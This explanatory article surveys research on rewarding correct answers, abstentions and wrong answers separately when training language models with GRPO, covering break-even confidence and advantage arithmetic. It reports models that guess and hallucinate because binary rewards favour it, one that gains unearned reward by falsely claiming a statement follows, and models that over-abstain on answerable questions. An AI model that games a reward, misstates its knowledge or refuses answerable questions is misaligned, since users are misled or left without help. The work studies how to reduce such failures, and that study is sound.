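# Rewarding correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers separately when training language models for truthfulness

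## Why abstention was given its own reward

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. Given a question, it continues with an answer, which reads much the same whether it is right or wrong. Researchers call the wrong answers hallucinations. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Adam Kalai, defines a hallucination as false information that a language model outputs. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, and accuracy is the share it answers correctly.

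In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A better response would have been an abstention, a reply that declines to answer, usually "I don't know". The abstention rate is the share of all questions that get such a reply.

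Part of the problem starts in pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate its text corpus. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the corpus contains no errors. Later stages of training could teach the model to decline such questions, depending on which responses they reward.

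One of those later stages is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which answers are checked automatically. The model responds to a question whose correct answer is on file. A grader, which may be a simple matching program or a second language model, compares the response with that answer and returns a number, the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make responses with high rewards more likely. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) describes the usual practice as giving a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. "I don't know" does not match the answer on file, so it also earns 0.

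### Why a binary reward favours guessing

Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If its best candidate answer has a 20% chance of being right, answering earns 0.2 on average and abstaining earns 0. Across 100 such questions, guessing would earn about 20 points and produce about 80 false statements. Training favours guessing because those false statements carry no penalty.

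Changing the reward values does not remove the incentive to guess as long as abstentions and wrong answers earn the same. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-valued baseline that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. The guess with a 20% chance of being correct then averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is still better than the −1 for abstaining. Even a random date with one chance in 365 averages slightly more than −1. Guessing and abstaining earn the same only when the guess has no chance of being correct. A reward with two values, the lower one given to both abstentions and wrong answers, is called a binary reward.

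Kalai and colleagues prove that under binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. The proof is trivial, as they note, and their argument rests mainly on how common such grading is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each response right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric under which an abstention may still score below a response that contains a hallucination. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. The same group repeated the case against accuracy scores in a journal article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

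The proposed remedy is to change how benchmarks are scored. But the same arithmetic applies to training, where its effect is more direct because the algorithm optimizes the score itself.

Better accuracy would reduce hallucinations but not eliminate them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, points out that a model of any size will be unable to answer some real questions, but can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

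Another approach is to leave the reward unchanged and tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. The prompt allowed abstention and set the penalty at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a 100-point penalty and one answer in ten wrong, the average score is about −9 per question, while a model that declined every question would score 0. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this behavior to habits fixed by earlier training. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only the habit and not its cause, because they did not train these models and could not vary the rewards used in training.

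### Three values and the break-even confidence

A ternary reward distinguishes abstentions from wrong answers, which a binary reward scores the same. It gives the highest reward, r_correct, for a correct answer, a lower one, r_abstain, for an abstention, and the lowest, r_wrong, for a wrong answer.

Suppose the model's answer has probability p of being right. Answering earns p · r_correct + (1 − p) · r_wrong on average, and abstaining earns r_abstain. The comparison between them does not change if one subtracts the same number from all three rewards or divides them all by the same positive number. So subtract r_abstain from each, then divide each by r_correct − r_abstain. A correct answer now pays 1, an abstention pays 0 and a wrong answer pays −λ, where

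λ = (r_abstain − r_wrong) / (r_correct − r_abstain).

This λ is the equivalent penalty, the cost of a wrong answer in units of what a correct answer gains over abstaining. On the new scale answering earns p − λ(1 − p), which is above zero exactly when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence, the probability of being correct at which answering and abstaining have the same expected reward. C. K. Chow derived the rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) for recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it.

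With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the equivalent penalty λ is 1 and the break-even confidence is 0.5. The guess with a 20% chance of being correct now averages −0.6, so abstaining earns a higher reward. That guess would break even if λ fell to 0.25.

| Rewards (correct, abstain, wrong) | Equivalent penalty λ | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|
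| 1, 0, 0 (binary) | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −0.5, −1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1, −0.25, −1 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0.3, −1 | 1.86 | 0.65 |
| 1, 0.5, −1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0, −10 | 10 | 0.91 |

The table puts two ways of setting the rewards on one scale. In the first, used in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), correct and wrong answers earn 1 and −1, and the abstention reward varies. In the second, used by Mohamadi and colleagues, abstention earns 0 and the penalty for a wrong answer is raised. Even a negative abstention reward of −0.5 in the first scheme makes "I don't know" the better choice when the chance of being right is below 25%. A penalty of 10 in the second scheme is equivalent to an abstention reward of about 0.82 in the first, well above the maximum of 0.3 that Jha and colleagues tried.

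Benchmark designers use the formula in reverse, choosing the confidence they want and calculating the penalty from it. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and 0.75 gives 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, on the view that a knowledge-base assistant should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. Exams for people, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, deducted marks for wrong answers long before these benchmarks did.

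Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question, because without it no single model can be the best for every user. A fixed ternary reward sets one threshold during training for everyone who later uses the model. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad and has no category for hedged answers or requests for clarification. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the same limits in their own three categories, which they call a "false trichotomy" but still prefer to a false dichotomy.

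### From knowledge graphs to language models

Researchers used the ternary reward for question answering before anyone trained a chatbot with it. In *Learning When Not to Answer*, Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019) worked with knowledge graphs, which are databases that link entities such as France and Paris by relations such as "capital of". Their system was a small neural network that started at the entity in the question, followed up to three links, and gave the entity where it stopped as its answer. Earlier systems of this type always answered, and they received a reward of 1 for the right entity and 0 for any other. In a commercial graph from Amazon's Alexa, the right entity was unreachable for 15.6% of the questions.

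Godin and colleagues added a "no answer" link to every entity. They considered keeping two reward values and giving "no answer" a full point whenever the graph contained no answer, but found that they could not train the system that way. Unanswerable questions share no pattern the network could learn, so it learned to output "no answer" every time. They therefore set the reward for "no answer" between the rewards for correct and wrong answers. After a coarse search, they chose 10 for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −0.1 for a wrong one.

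On FB15k-237, a public graph, the network with the binary reward answered every question and got 24.75% right. With the ternary reward it answered 58% of the questions and got 40.1% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell by 1.3 points to 23.45%, while wrong answers fell from about 75% to 35%. On the Alexa graph, wrong answers fell from 83% to about 25%, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Errors fell far more than accuracy did, but the binary-reward networks were wrong on at least three-quarters of the questions, and at that error rate most abstentions replace a wrong answer.

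In the setting Godin and colleagues chose after searching over reward values, the equivalent penalty is 0.01, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 1%. The network still declined two questions in five. When they cut the reward for a correct answer to 0.625, the break-even confidence rose only to about 14%, yet the network answered almost nothing. At the accuracy of the ordinary network, answering every question would have earned roughly 0.08 per question under those rewards, against 0 for refusing them all, so training had settled on the behaviour with the lower reward. The break-even confidence shows which choice has the higher expected reward for a system that knows its own chances of being right, but training may not find that choice.

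*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used the same three outcomes to score language models. It is a benchmark of 4,409 factual questions for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model receives search results along with the question. Human graders give 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with harmless errors, 0 for a missing one and −1 for an incorrect one. "Missing" covers "I don't know", empty output and requests to clarify the question. Automatic grading gives perfect and acceptable answers the same score, so the possible scores are 1, 0 and −1. Yang and colleagues call the average score over all questions "truthfulness".

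TruthRL, which first appeared in September 2025 and then at the ICML conference in 2026, turned this score into a training reward. It shares eight authors with CRAG and takes its training questions from there. Wei and colleagues write the truthfulness score in a general form:

truthfulness = w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · abstention rate − w₃ · hallucination rate.

The default weights are w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and w₃ = 1, so the score is accuracy minus hallucination rate. TruthRL's standard reward, used with the GRPO algorithm, is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so the average reward equals this score. TruthRL therefore trains models on the same measure it uses to evaluate them, which puts baselines trained only for accuracy at a disadvantage.

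The weights also set how likely an answer must be to be right before answering scores better than abstaining. At the default weights, a model that gets 40% right and 40% wrong and abstains on the rest scores 0, while a more cautious one that gets 30% right and 10% wrong scores 20. If each abstention counts −0.5, both score −10. The default also gives 0 to a program that prints "I don't know" in reply to every question. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored −4.4 on CRAG before any such training and without search results, with 40.1% right and 44.5% wrong. By this measure the program is more truthful than Llama, so a truthfulness score needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

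Reinforced Hesitation, the method of Mohamadi and colleagues, followed in November 2025. It fixes the rewards for correct answers and abstentions at 1 and 0, and the developer sets the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, according to how much harm that answer would do. TruthRL's standard setting corresponds to λ = 1. In January 2026 Jha and colleagues, who name Godin's paper as their model, varied the abstention reward instead, over a range that corresponds to penalties from about 0.03 to 1.86.

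## How three reward values become a training signal

What the model learns about abstaining depends on how the training algorithm uses the three reward values to adjust its parameters. The model never calculates the break-even confidence during training.

TruthRL uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which draws several responses to the same question and compares their rewards. The effect of a reward therefore depends on what the other responses earned. An abstention that earns 0 is encouraged when the other responses are wrong and discouraged when they are correct.

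### One step, from sampling to update

Suppose a question asks for a person's birthday, and the current model writes eight responses. The model picks each fragment of text partly at random, so the responses differ. Two give the right date, two are "I don't know", and four give wrong dates. The grader assigns a reward to each response.

GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their average. Wei and colleagues give the formula for the result, the advantage:

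A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n)) / std(r_1, …, r_n).

Here r_i is the reward of response i and n is the number of responses in the group. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger effect when the advantage is larger in magnitude.

With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the eight rewards add up to −2 and average −0.25. A correct answer is 1.25 above that average, an abstention 0.25 above it, and a wrong answer 0.75 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, 0.83, gives advantages of 1.51, 0.30 and −0.90. The table repeats the calculation for TruthRL's binary baseline and for larger penalties. Its last column shows the differences before the division.

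| Rewards (correct, abstain, wrong) | Advantage, correct | Advantage, abstain | Advantage, wrong | Before the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1 (binary) | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 | 1.25, 0.25, −0.75 |
| 1, 0, −10 | 1.09 | 0.90 | −1.00 | 5.75, 4.75, −5.25 |
| 1, 0, −100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | −1.00 | 50.75, 49.75, −50.25 |

Under the binary reward, the update discourages the two abstentions exactly as much as the four wrong dates. A third reward value distinguishes abstentions from wrong dates, so the update now encourages the abstentions, though less strongly than the correct answers.

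Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 barely changes the advantage of a wrong answer, which moves from −0.90 to −1.00, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the rewards a standard spread however far apart they are. But the gap in advantage between a correct answer and an abstention falls from 1.21 to 0.19, and at a penalty of 100 it is 0.02. So under standard GRPO, a harsher penalty does little to increase the push against errors in such a group and mostly removes the incentive to prefer a correct answer to "I don't know".

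With the division, the advantages also depend on the three values only through the equivalent penalty λ, because shifting or rescaling all the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. For example, rewards of 1, 0.5 and −1 produce the same advantages as 1, 0 and −3.

Once it has the advantages, the algorithm changes the model's parameters. For each fragment of each response, it compares the probability under the model being updated with the probability under the model that wrote the response. Call this ratio w. The quantity it maximises, averaged over fragments and then over responses, is

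min(w · A_i, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i),

minus a term that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, usually the model as it stood before this training. A positive advantage rewards raising w above 1, and a negative one rewards lowering it. The clip function holds w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to change a fragment's probability much further in a single step.

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If the model reasons for a page about someone's birthday and then abstains, a positive advantage reinforces the whole page as well as the final "I don't know". Averaging over the tokens in each response keeps a long response from counting for more than a short one.

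### When a group reinforces abstention

With rewards of 1, 0 and −λ, a group of n responses with c correct and w wrong answers has an average reward of (c − λw)/n, where w now stands for a count. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive exactly when the average is negative, which means when

λw > c.

At λ = 1, the update reinforces abstention if the group has more wrong answers than correct ones, suppresses it if there are more correct answers, and does neither if the numbers are equal. The number of abstentions in the group affects the size of the advantage but not its sign.

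The same condition can be written as c/(c + w) < λ/(1 + λ). The left side is the share of a group's attempted answers that are correct, which is a rough estimate of the model's chance of being right. The right side is the break-even confidence. In the birthday example, the estimate is two out of six, or 33%, which is below the break-even confidence of 50%.

An estimate from six answers is often wrong. If the true chance of being right is 60%, answering is the better choice at λ = 1, but wrong answers still outnumber correct ones in about 18% of groups with six answers, and those groups reinforce abstention. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones in about 54% of groups, and the rest are ties. The model learns the better choice only because training averages over many groups.

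Wei and colleagues compare the binary and ternary rewards using a group of two responses, an abstention and a wrong answer. Under the binary reward both earn −1, so both have an advantage of zero and the update treats them the same. Under the ternary reward the abstention gets an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer −1. They then sort the larger groups that occur in training into two types. A "pro-abstention" group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, and an "anti-abstention" group contains an abstention and at least one correct answer.

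The first label is right, since abstention has a positive advantage in every such group. The second label, "anti-abstention", doesn't match the arithmetic. It applies to the birthday group, which contains two correct answers, but abstentions in that group have an advantage of 0.30. In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the abstention's advantage is 0.90. Abstention has a negative advantage only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones. For example, swapping the birthday group's numbers of correct and wrong answers gives four correct answers, two abstentions and two wrong answers, and the advantage of abstaining becomes −0.30.

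The label is defensible in a narrower sense. A correct answer always has a higher advantage than an abstention in the same group, so the update makes abstaining less likely relative to the correct answer. But the update can still make abstaining more likely overall by shifting probability away from the wrong answers.

Wei and colleagues tracked both types of group while training Llama 3.1 8B with the ternary reward. The share of abstentions rose steadily in groups without a correct answer and fell in groups with one. The fall is compatible with the counting rule if most groups with a correct answer had more correct answers than wrong ones. That is likely, because the model started with nearly as many right answers as wrong ones on CRAG, and excluding groups without a correct answer raises the ratio of right to wrong. However, the curves don't isolate the effect of the advantage, because the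 questions in each type can change during training. Each group is classified by the responses the model gives at that point. Splitting the groups with a correct answer by whether correct or wrong answers were more common would have tested the explanation directly.

In the same experiment, the binary reward quickly drove abstention to almost nothing, while the ternary reward preserved some. Abstention falls under a binary reward because its advantage is negative whenever the group contains a correct answer and zero otherwise. Wrong answers have the same advantages, but every response that the update reinforces is an attempt to answer, so the model can learn to attempt even the questions it cannot answer.

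### Groups with only one or two kinds of outcome

The birthday group contains all three outcomes, and only in such groups does the size of the penalty affect the advantages. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, show what happens when a group contains just two reward values. Let ρ be the share of responses with the higher one. Those responses lie above the average by (1 − ρ) times the gap between the two values, and the standard deviation is that same gap times √(ρ(1 − ρ)). The gap cancels, leaving

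A_high = √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and A_low = −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

Neither expression contains the rewards, so the size of the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't affect the advantages in these groups, as long as it isn't zero. In a group of two abstentions and six wrong answers, the abstentions get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58 whether the penalty is 0.01 points or 100. With no penalty, all eight rewards are equal and the advantages are zero.

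The same holds for the other pairs. If a group has only correct and wrong answers, a larger penalty doesn't discourage wrong answers more strongly. If it has only correct answers and abstentions, the size of the abstention reward makes no difference as long as it stays below the reward for a correct answer.

If all eight responses have the same outcome, every reward equals the average and the group contributes nothing to the reward signal. Eight wrong answers therefore don't change the model, even with a penalty of 100, because the sample contains no better response to reinforce. The same is true of eight abstentions, even if the model could have answered the question.

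Some training programs discard these uniform groups and sample new questions until the batch is full. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that this doesn't change the reward's expected effect on training per sampled response. Each update contains more informative groups, but the program has to generate more responses to find them. Discarding uniform groups therefore cannot reverse the direction of training if a model has begun to abstain on nearly everything.

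The effect of losing the penalty's size depends on how often groups contain all three outcomes. He and colleagues counted these groups in a training method that states in the prompt how sure the model must be before answering and sets the penalty to match. Groups with three reward values were rare and became rarer. Groups with a single value eventually dominated, and most of the rest had two. The model therefore received little information about which penalty applied, and it abstained at nearly the same rate regardless of the confidence level in the prompt.

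They also tested the division by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with and without it, using their own version of the method. With the division, the abstention rates for required confidences of 10%, 50% and 90% were nearly the same throughout training. Without it, the model abstained more when the required confidence was higher. This is good evidence that the division was hiding the penalty's effect, since the runs differed only in the division.

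The result concerns a single model that has to follow many penalties, which is harder than learning one. A fixed reward can still have an effect through the groups that contain all three outcomes. When Wei and colleagues kept the division and changed only the reward for abstaining, from −0.5 to 0.5, the abstention rate more than doubled.

### Leaving out the division

Dr. GRPO is a variant that subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation. According to He and colleagues, its developers dropped the division because it weights questions differently depending on their difficulty. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO for the logic-puzzle experiments with Reinforced Hesitation, in which the penalty ranged from 0 to 20.

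The last column of the table above gives the advantages under this variant. A correct answer's advantage stays exactly one point above an abstention's at every penalty, whereas the division would have shrunk the gap. Wrong answers are discouraged more strongly as the penalty grows, with their advantage falling from −0.75 at λ = 1 to −5.25 at λ = 10. The advantages in two-outcome groups also depend on the penalty again. With four abstentions and four wrong answers, they are 0.5 and −0.5 at λ = 1 but 5 and −5 at λ = 10.

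This variant also preserves the break-even confidence on average. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, prove a general result about the choice between two kinds of response. Applied to abstention, it concerns a question on which the model abstains with probability u and, when it answers, is right with probability p. The expected sum of the advantages of the group's abstentions is

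(n − 1) · u(1 − u) · [λ(1 − p) − p].

The proof compares each abstention with the other n − 1 responses, which the model draws independently. An abstention earns 0, while each of the other responses earns, on average, (1 − u) times the expected reward of answering, p − λ(1 − p). Multiplying the difference by the expected number of abstentions in the group gives the formula.

The bracket is positive exactly when p is below the break-even confidence, λ/(1 + λ). So for any group size, the average push favours abstention below that confidence and answering above it. The factor u(1 − u) scales the push, and is 0.25 when the model abstains half the time and about 0.01 when it abstains on one response in a hundred. A model that hardly ever abstains on a question therefore gets only a weak push to do so, however badly it answers. The push to start answering is equally weakened for a model that almost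 always abstains.

When the penalty keeps its full size, a few groups with heavily penalized mistakes can dominate an update, and the number of such groups varies from batch to batch. He and colleagues found that the abstention rate fluctuated sharply when they trained with undivided advantages and let the penalty grow without limit as the required confidence approached 100%. They cite other researchers who defend the division because it adapts the size of the update and can make training more stable. In their own comparison, removing the division had no consistent effect on the model's ability to answer.

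### How the division moves the break-even confidence

Dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of an advantage, so the counting rule λw > c holds within each group with or without the division. But the division changes how much weight each group receives when the algorithm adds them up.

Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is λ = 10, and take two groups of eight responses. The first has four abstentions and four correct answers, and the second has four abstentions and four wrong answers. Without division by the group's standard deviation, each abstention gets −0.5 in the first group and 5 in the second, so ten groups of the first kind balance one of the second, as a penalty of 10 requires. With the division, each abstention gets −1 in the first group and 1 in the second, so the two groups cancel, as they would without the division if the penalty were 1.

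Each push has the right sign for its own question, but the two can interfere because the questions share the model's parameters, so an update from one also changes what the model does on the other. The same problem arises on a single question when the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, because the groups of answers it produces will vary.

Che and colleagues analyse the case in which the model already abstains on most responses, so a group typically contains at most one answer. In a group of eight with seven abstentions, the lone answer has an advantage of √7 ≈ 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. On average, training therefore favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. With λ = 10, the intended break-even confidence is 91%, but training still favours giving an answer with a 70% chance of being right, even though it loses 2.3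 points on average.

Once several responses in a large group attempt an answer, the intended break-even confidence applies again. When the model's confidence on a question is between 50% and that threshold, training therefore pushes it toward answering if few responses attempt an answer and toward abstaining if more do. Che and colleagues infer that the model settles in between, at an answer rate on the order of one response per group. On those questions, the group size, a technical setting, would determine how often the model abstains, instead of the penalty the developer chose.

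Che and colleagues confirmed that the penalty loses its effect, first by enumerating the possible groups and then with data from a real model. In the second test, they trained only a four-parameter switch between answering and abstaining, which took a fixed signal from Qwen2.5-1.5B as input, using groups of 64 and 256. When answers were scarce enough, the training update was the same at penalties of 1, 4 and 9. They trained the full model only without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so these experiments support the mechanism but don't show how large the effect is in ordinary GRPO training.

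TruthRL's standard setting avoids this distortion because it has λ = 1 and a break-even confidence of 50%. As the mirror-image groups described earlier show, swapping the correct and wrong answers in any group at λ = 1 reverses the sign of the abstention's advantage without changing its size. When an answer is equally likely to be correct or wrong, there is therefore no average push toward or away from abstaining, with or without the division.

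In an appendix, Bottman and Oblomkov study the more general choice between a certain payoff b and a gamble that pays r if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Abstaining is a certain payoff of this kind. Adding λ to the rewards 1, 0 and −λ gives λ + 1 for a correct answer, λ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so b = λ and r = λ + 1. Without the division, if the model is equally likely to take the certain option on every question, the average push changes sign when the average success rate times r equals b. They argue that with the division, this threshold also depends on the group size, how often the model takes the certain option, and how success rates vary across questions. Two sets of questions with the same average success rate can therefore have different thresholds.

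They calculated the shift for a three-billion-parameter model on an artificial logic task, where the model judges whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They looked at statements that do not follow. The model gets a certain payoff if it falsely claims that such a statement follows, because the reward does not check that claim. It gambles if it says that the statement does not follow and supports this with a list of everything that does, because a program checks the list. They estimated the success rate on each of 1,000 problems from 16 sampled answers per problem, and it was 0.77 overall. They then summed over every possible composition of a group of eight answers.

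Without the division, the push changed sign at r/b ≈ 1.3, close to the expected 1/0.77. With the division, it changed sign at r/b = 1, where a successful gamble earns no more reward than the certain option. Groups in which every gamble succeeded caused this shift. Just above r = b, the rewards in such a group differ only slightly, but dividing by their equally small spread produces a full-sized push toward the gamble. On this set of problems, those groups outweighed the rest.

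In abstention terms, r always exceeds b by exactly one point. A model with the same spread of success rates should start to favour abstaining once the penalty passes about 3.4, where the break-even confidence reaches 77%. The calculation implies that, with the division, the average push would favour answering at any finite penalty. Bottman and Oblomkov ran all their training without the division and describe the shifted threshold as an untested prediction. The calculation also rests on one model and one task, with many problems on which the gamble almost always succeeds. A harder set of questions would contain fewer such problems and could move the threshold by a different amount.

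## Producing and grading "I don't know" during training

GRPO can reinforce an abstention only if the model writes one while sampling and the grader recognises it. The middle reward, given for abstaining, has no effect on questions where the model never writes "I don't know". When the grader misjudges a response, that response receives the wrong one of the three rewards.

How often a group contains an abstention depends heavily on the questions. Jha and colleagues trained Granite-3.3-2B, a small open model from IBM, on MedMCQA, which has multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and on Hendrycks Math, which has hard mathematics problems with free-form answers. Before training, with abstention allowed, the model abstained on 6.6% of the medical questions and 0.03% of the mathematics problems. During training, each group consisted of eight responses to the same question. If the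 abstention rate were the same on every question, about 42% of the medical groups and roughly one in 400 mathematics groups would contain at least one abstention.

After GRPO training with an abstention reward of −0.25, Granite abstained on none of the mathematics test problems. It got 66% right, up from 46%, and the rest wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute the lack of abstentions to insufficient exploration, arguing that the model said "I don't know" too rarely for the algorithm to learn it. The group counts support this, but the low abstention reward may also have contributed. At −0.25, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 37.5%. The model was already right more often than that, so many of its few abstentions would have had negative advantages. A run that raised only the abstention reward could have separated the two causes, but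 they report none for mathematics.

### Prompts that permit abstention

The simplest way to get abstentions is to ask for them in the prompt. Wei and colleagues told the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain and "invalid question" if the question rested on a false premise. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on about 15% of CRAG questions before they trained it, or 8% when it had search results. Jha and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the medical questions and told the model to answer only if certain. For logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues required "I don't know" whenever the model was not confident or could not finish within 4,000 tokens. Their mathematics prompt also stated the three rewards.

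Such instructions do not reliably make a model take the penalty for a mistake into account. Mohamadi and colleagues stated penalties to eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 and Kimi K2. The models rarely abstained overall, but the rate varied by subject. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, no model chose "I don't know", with or without a stated penalty. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% with a 100-point penalty, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%.

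Abstention also stayed near zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but this is weaker evidence than the MedQA result. The models got 85–96% of the GSM8K problems right, and the break-even confidence is only 83% at a penalty of 5, so answering everything was reasonable at the lower penalties. The MedQA result is harder to justify, because error rates there ranged from 6% to 36% and a penalty of 100 requires 99% confidence. In one GSM8K example, DeepSeek-V3's response described a salary problem as ambiguous and "I don't know" as the safest reply given the 5-point penalty, but then gave a wrong number.

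Results from 2026 are more mixed. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the stated confidence threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four would have scored higher by always abstaining. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) used a prompt with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Moon reports that abstention hardly changed with the penalty.

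Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, asked twelve models for engineering calculations on steel beams and spinning disks, some of which would have collapsed or burst. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs without being warned that there were any. Opus 5 rejected only 9 of 18 impossible disks and Opus 4.8 only 5, but neither accepted any once the prompt set a confidence target. A prompt can therefore change the behavior of recent models considerably. This may not extend to factual recall, because a model can calculate that a disk will burst but may have nothing to check a wrongly recalled birthday against.

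Moon's own experiments suggest that the wording of the prompt can matter more than the stakes. They tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed the abstention rate (−0.8 points). When forced to answer, the same models got 35–61% of questions right, so they must have declined many that they could have answered.

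Poor self-knowledge does not fully explain this. Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct and asked whether to give it. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold. The reward for abstaining may have more influence than the penalty. *I-CALM* (2026) offered 0.4 points for "I don't know" in the prompt, and Moon reports that its models responded far more to this reward than to the size of the error penalty.

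For training, a prompt has to produce a mixture of answers and abstentions, but the abstentions don't have to be on the right questions, because the model can then learn from the reward when to abstain. Without GRPO's division, the average push is scaled by u(1 − u), where u is the abstention rate. This factor is 0.16 at an abstention rate of 20%, 0.08 at 91%, and 0.0003 at Granite's 0.03%.

### Teaching abstention before reinforcement learning

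If the prompt produces too few abstentions, developers can first use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce examples of them. R-Tuning, a method Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the correct answer with "I don't know" on questions beyond the model's knowledge, which developers must first identify.

Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and marked the question as out-of-knowledge if none was correct. They changed the target answer for these questions to "I don't know", kept the correct answers for the rest, and fine-tuned the model on the result. In a variant, they fine-tuned the model on its own reasoning, using a response that ended in "I don't know" for each out-of-knowledge question and one that reached the correct answer for each of the others. Both methods are baselines for TruthRL, which in its standard form starts GRPO without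 this fine-tuning.

Requiring 256 failures is a strict test. A question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of failing all 256 attempts. At a 5% success rate the chance is practically zero, so the question keeps its correct answer as the label and the model learns to attempt it. Under a ternary reward with λ = 1, abstaining on the same question would earn a higher expected reward. R-Tuning with these labels therefore teaches a far lower confidence threshold for answering than TruthRL's reward does.

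Jha and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning as a warm start for GRPO and compared two ways of choosing which answers to replace with "I don't know". One replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. The other followed R-Tuning and replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. Random labels carry no information about what the model knows and only make abstention common enough to sample. If the model abstained 30% of the time, about 94% of groups of eight responses would contain at least one abstention.

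The table shows their results for Granite. Conditional accuracy, calculated here from the published percentages, is the share of correct answers among the questions the model answered.

| Questions and preparation | Abstention reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, untrained | – | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% | 46% |
| Mathematics, GRPO only | −0.25 | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% | 66% |
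| Mathematics, random labels | −0.5 | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% | 57% |
| Mathematics, R-Tuning labels | −0.95 | 25.2% | 69.4% | 5.4% | 27% |
| Mathematics, R-Tuning labels | −0.5 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% | 39% |
| Mathematics, R-Tuning labels | −0.25 | 8.6% | 10.1% | 81.2% | 46% |
| Mathematics, R-Tuning labels | 0 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 96.1% | 49% |
| Medical, untrained | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 48% |
| Medical, random labels | −0.5 | 39.0% | 58.0% | 3.0% | 40% |
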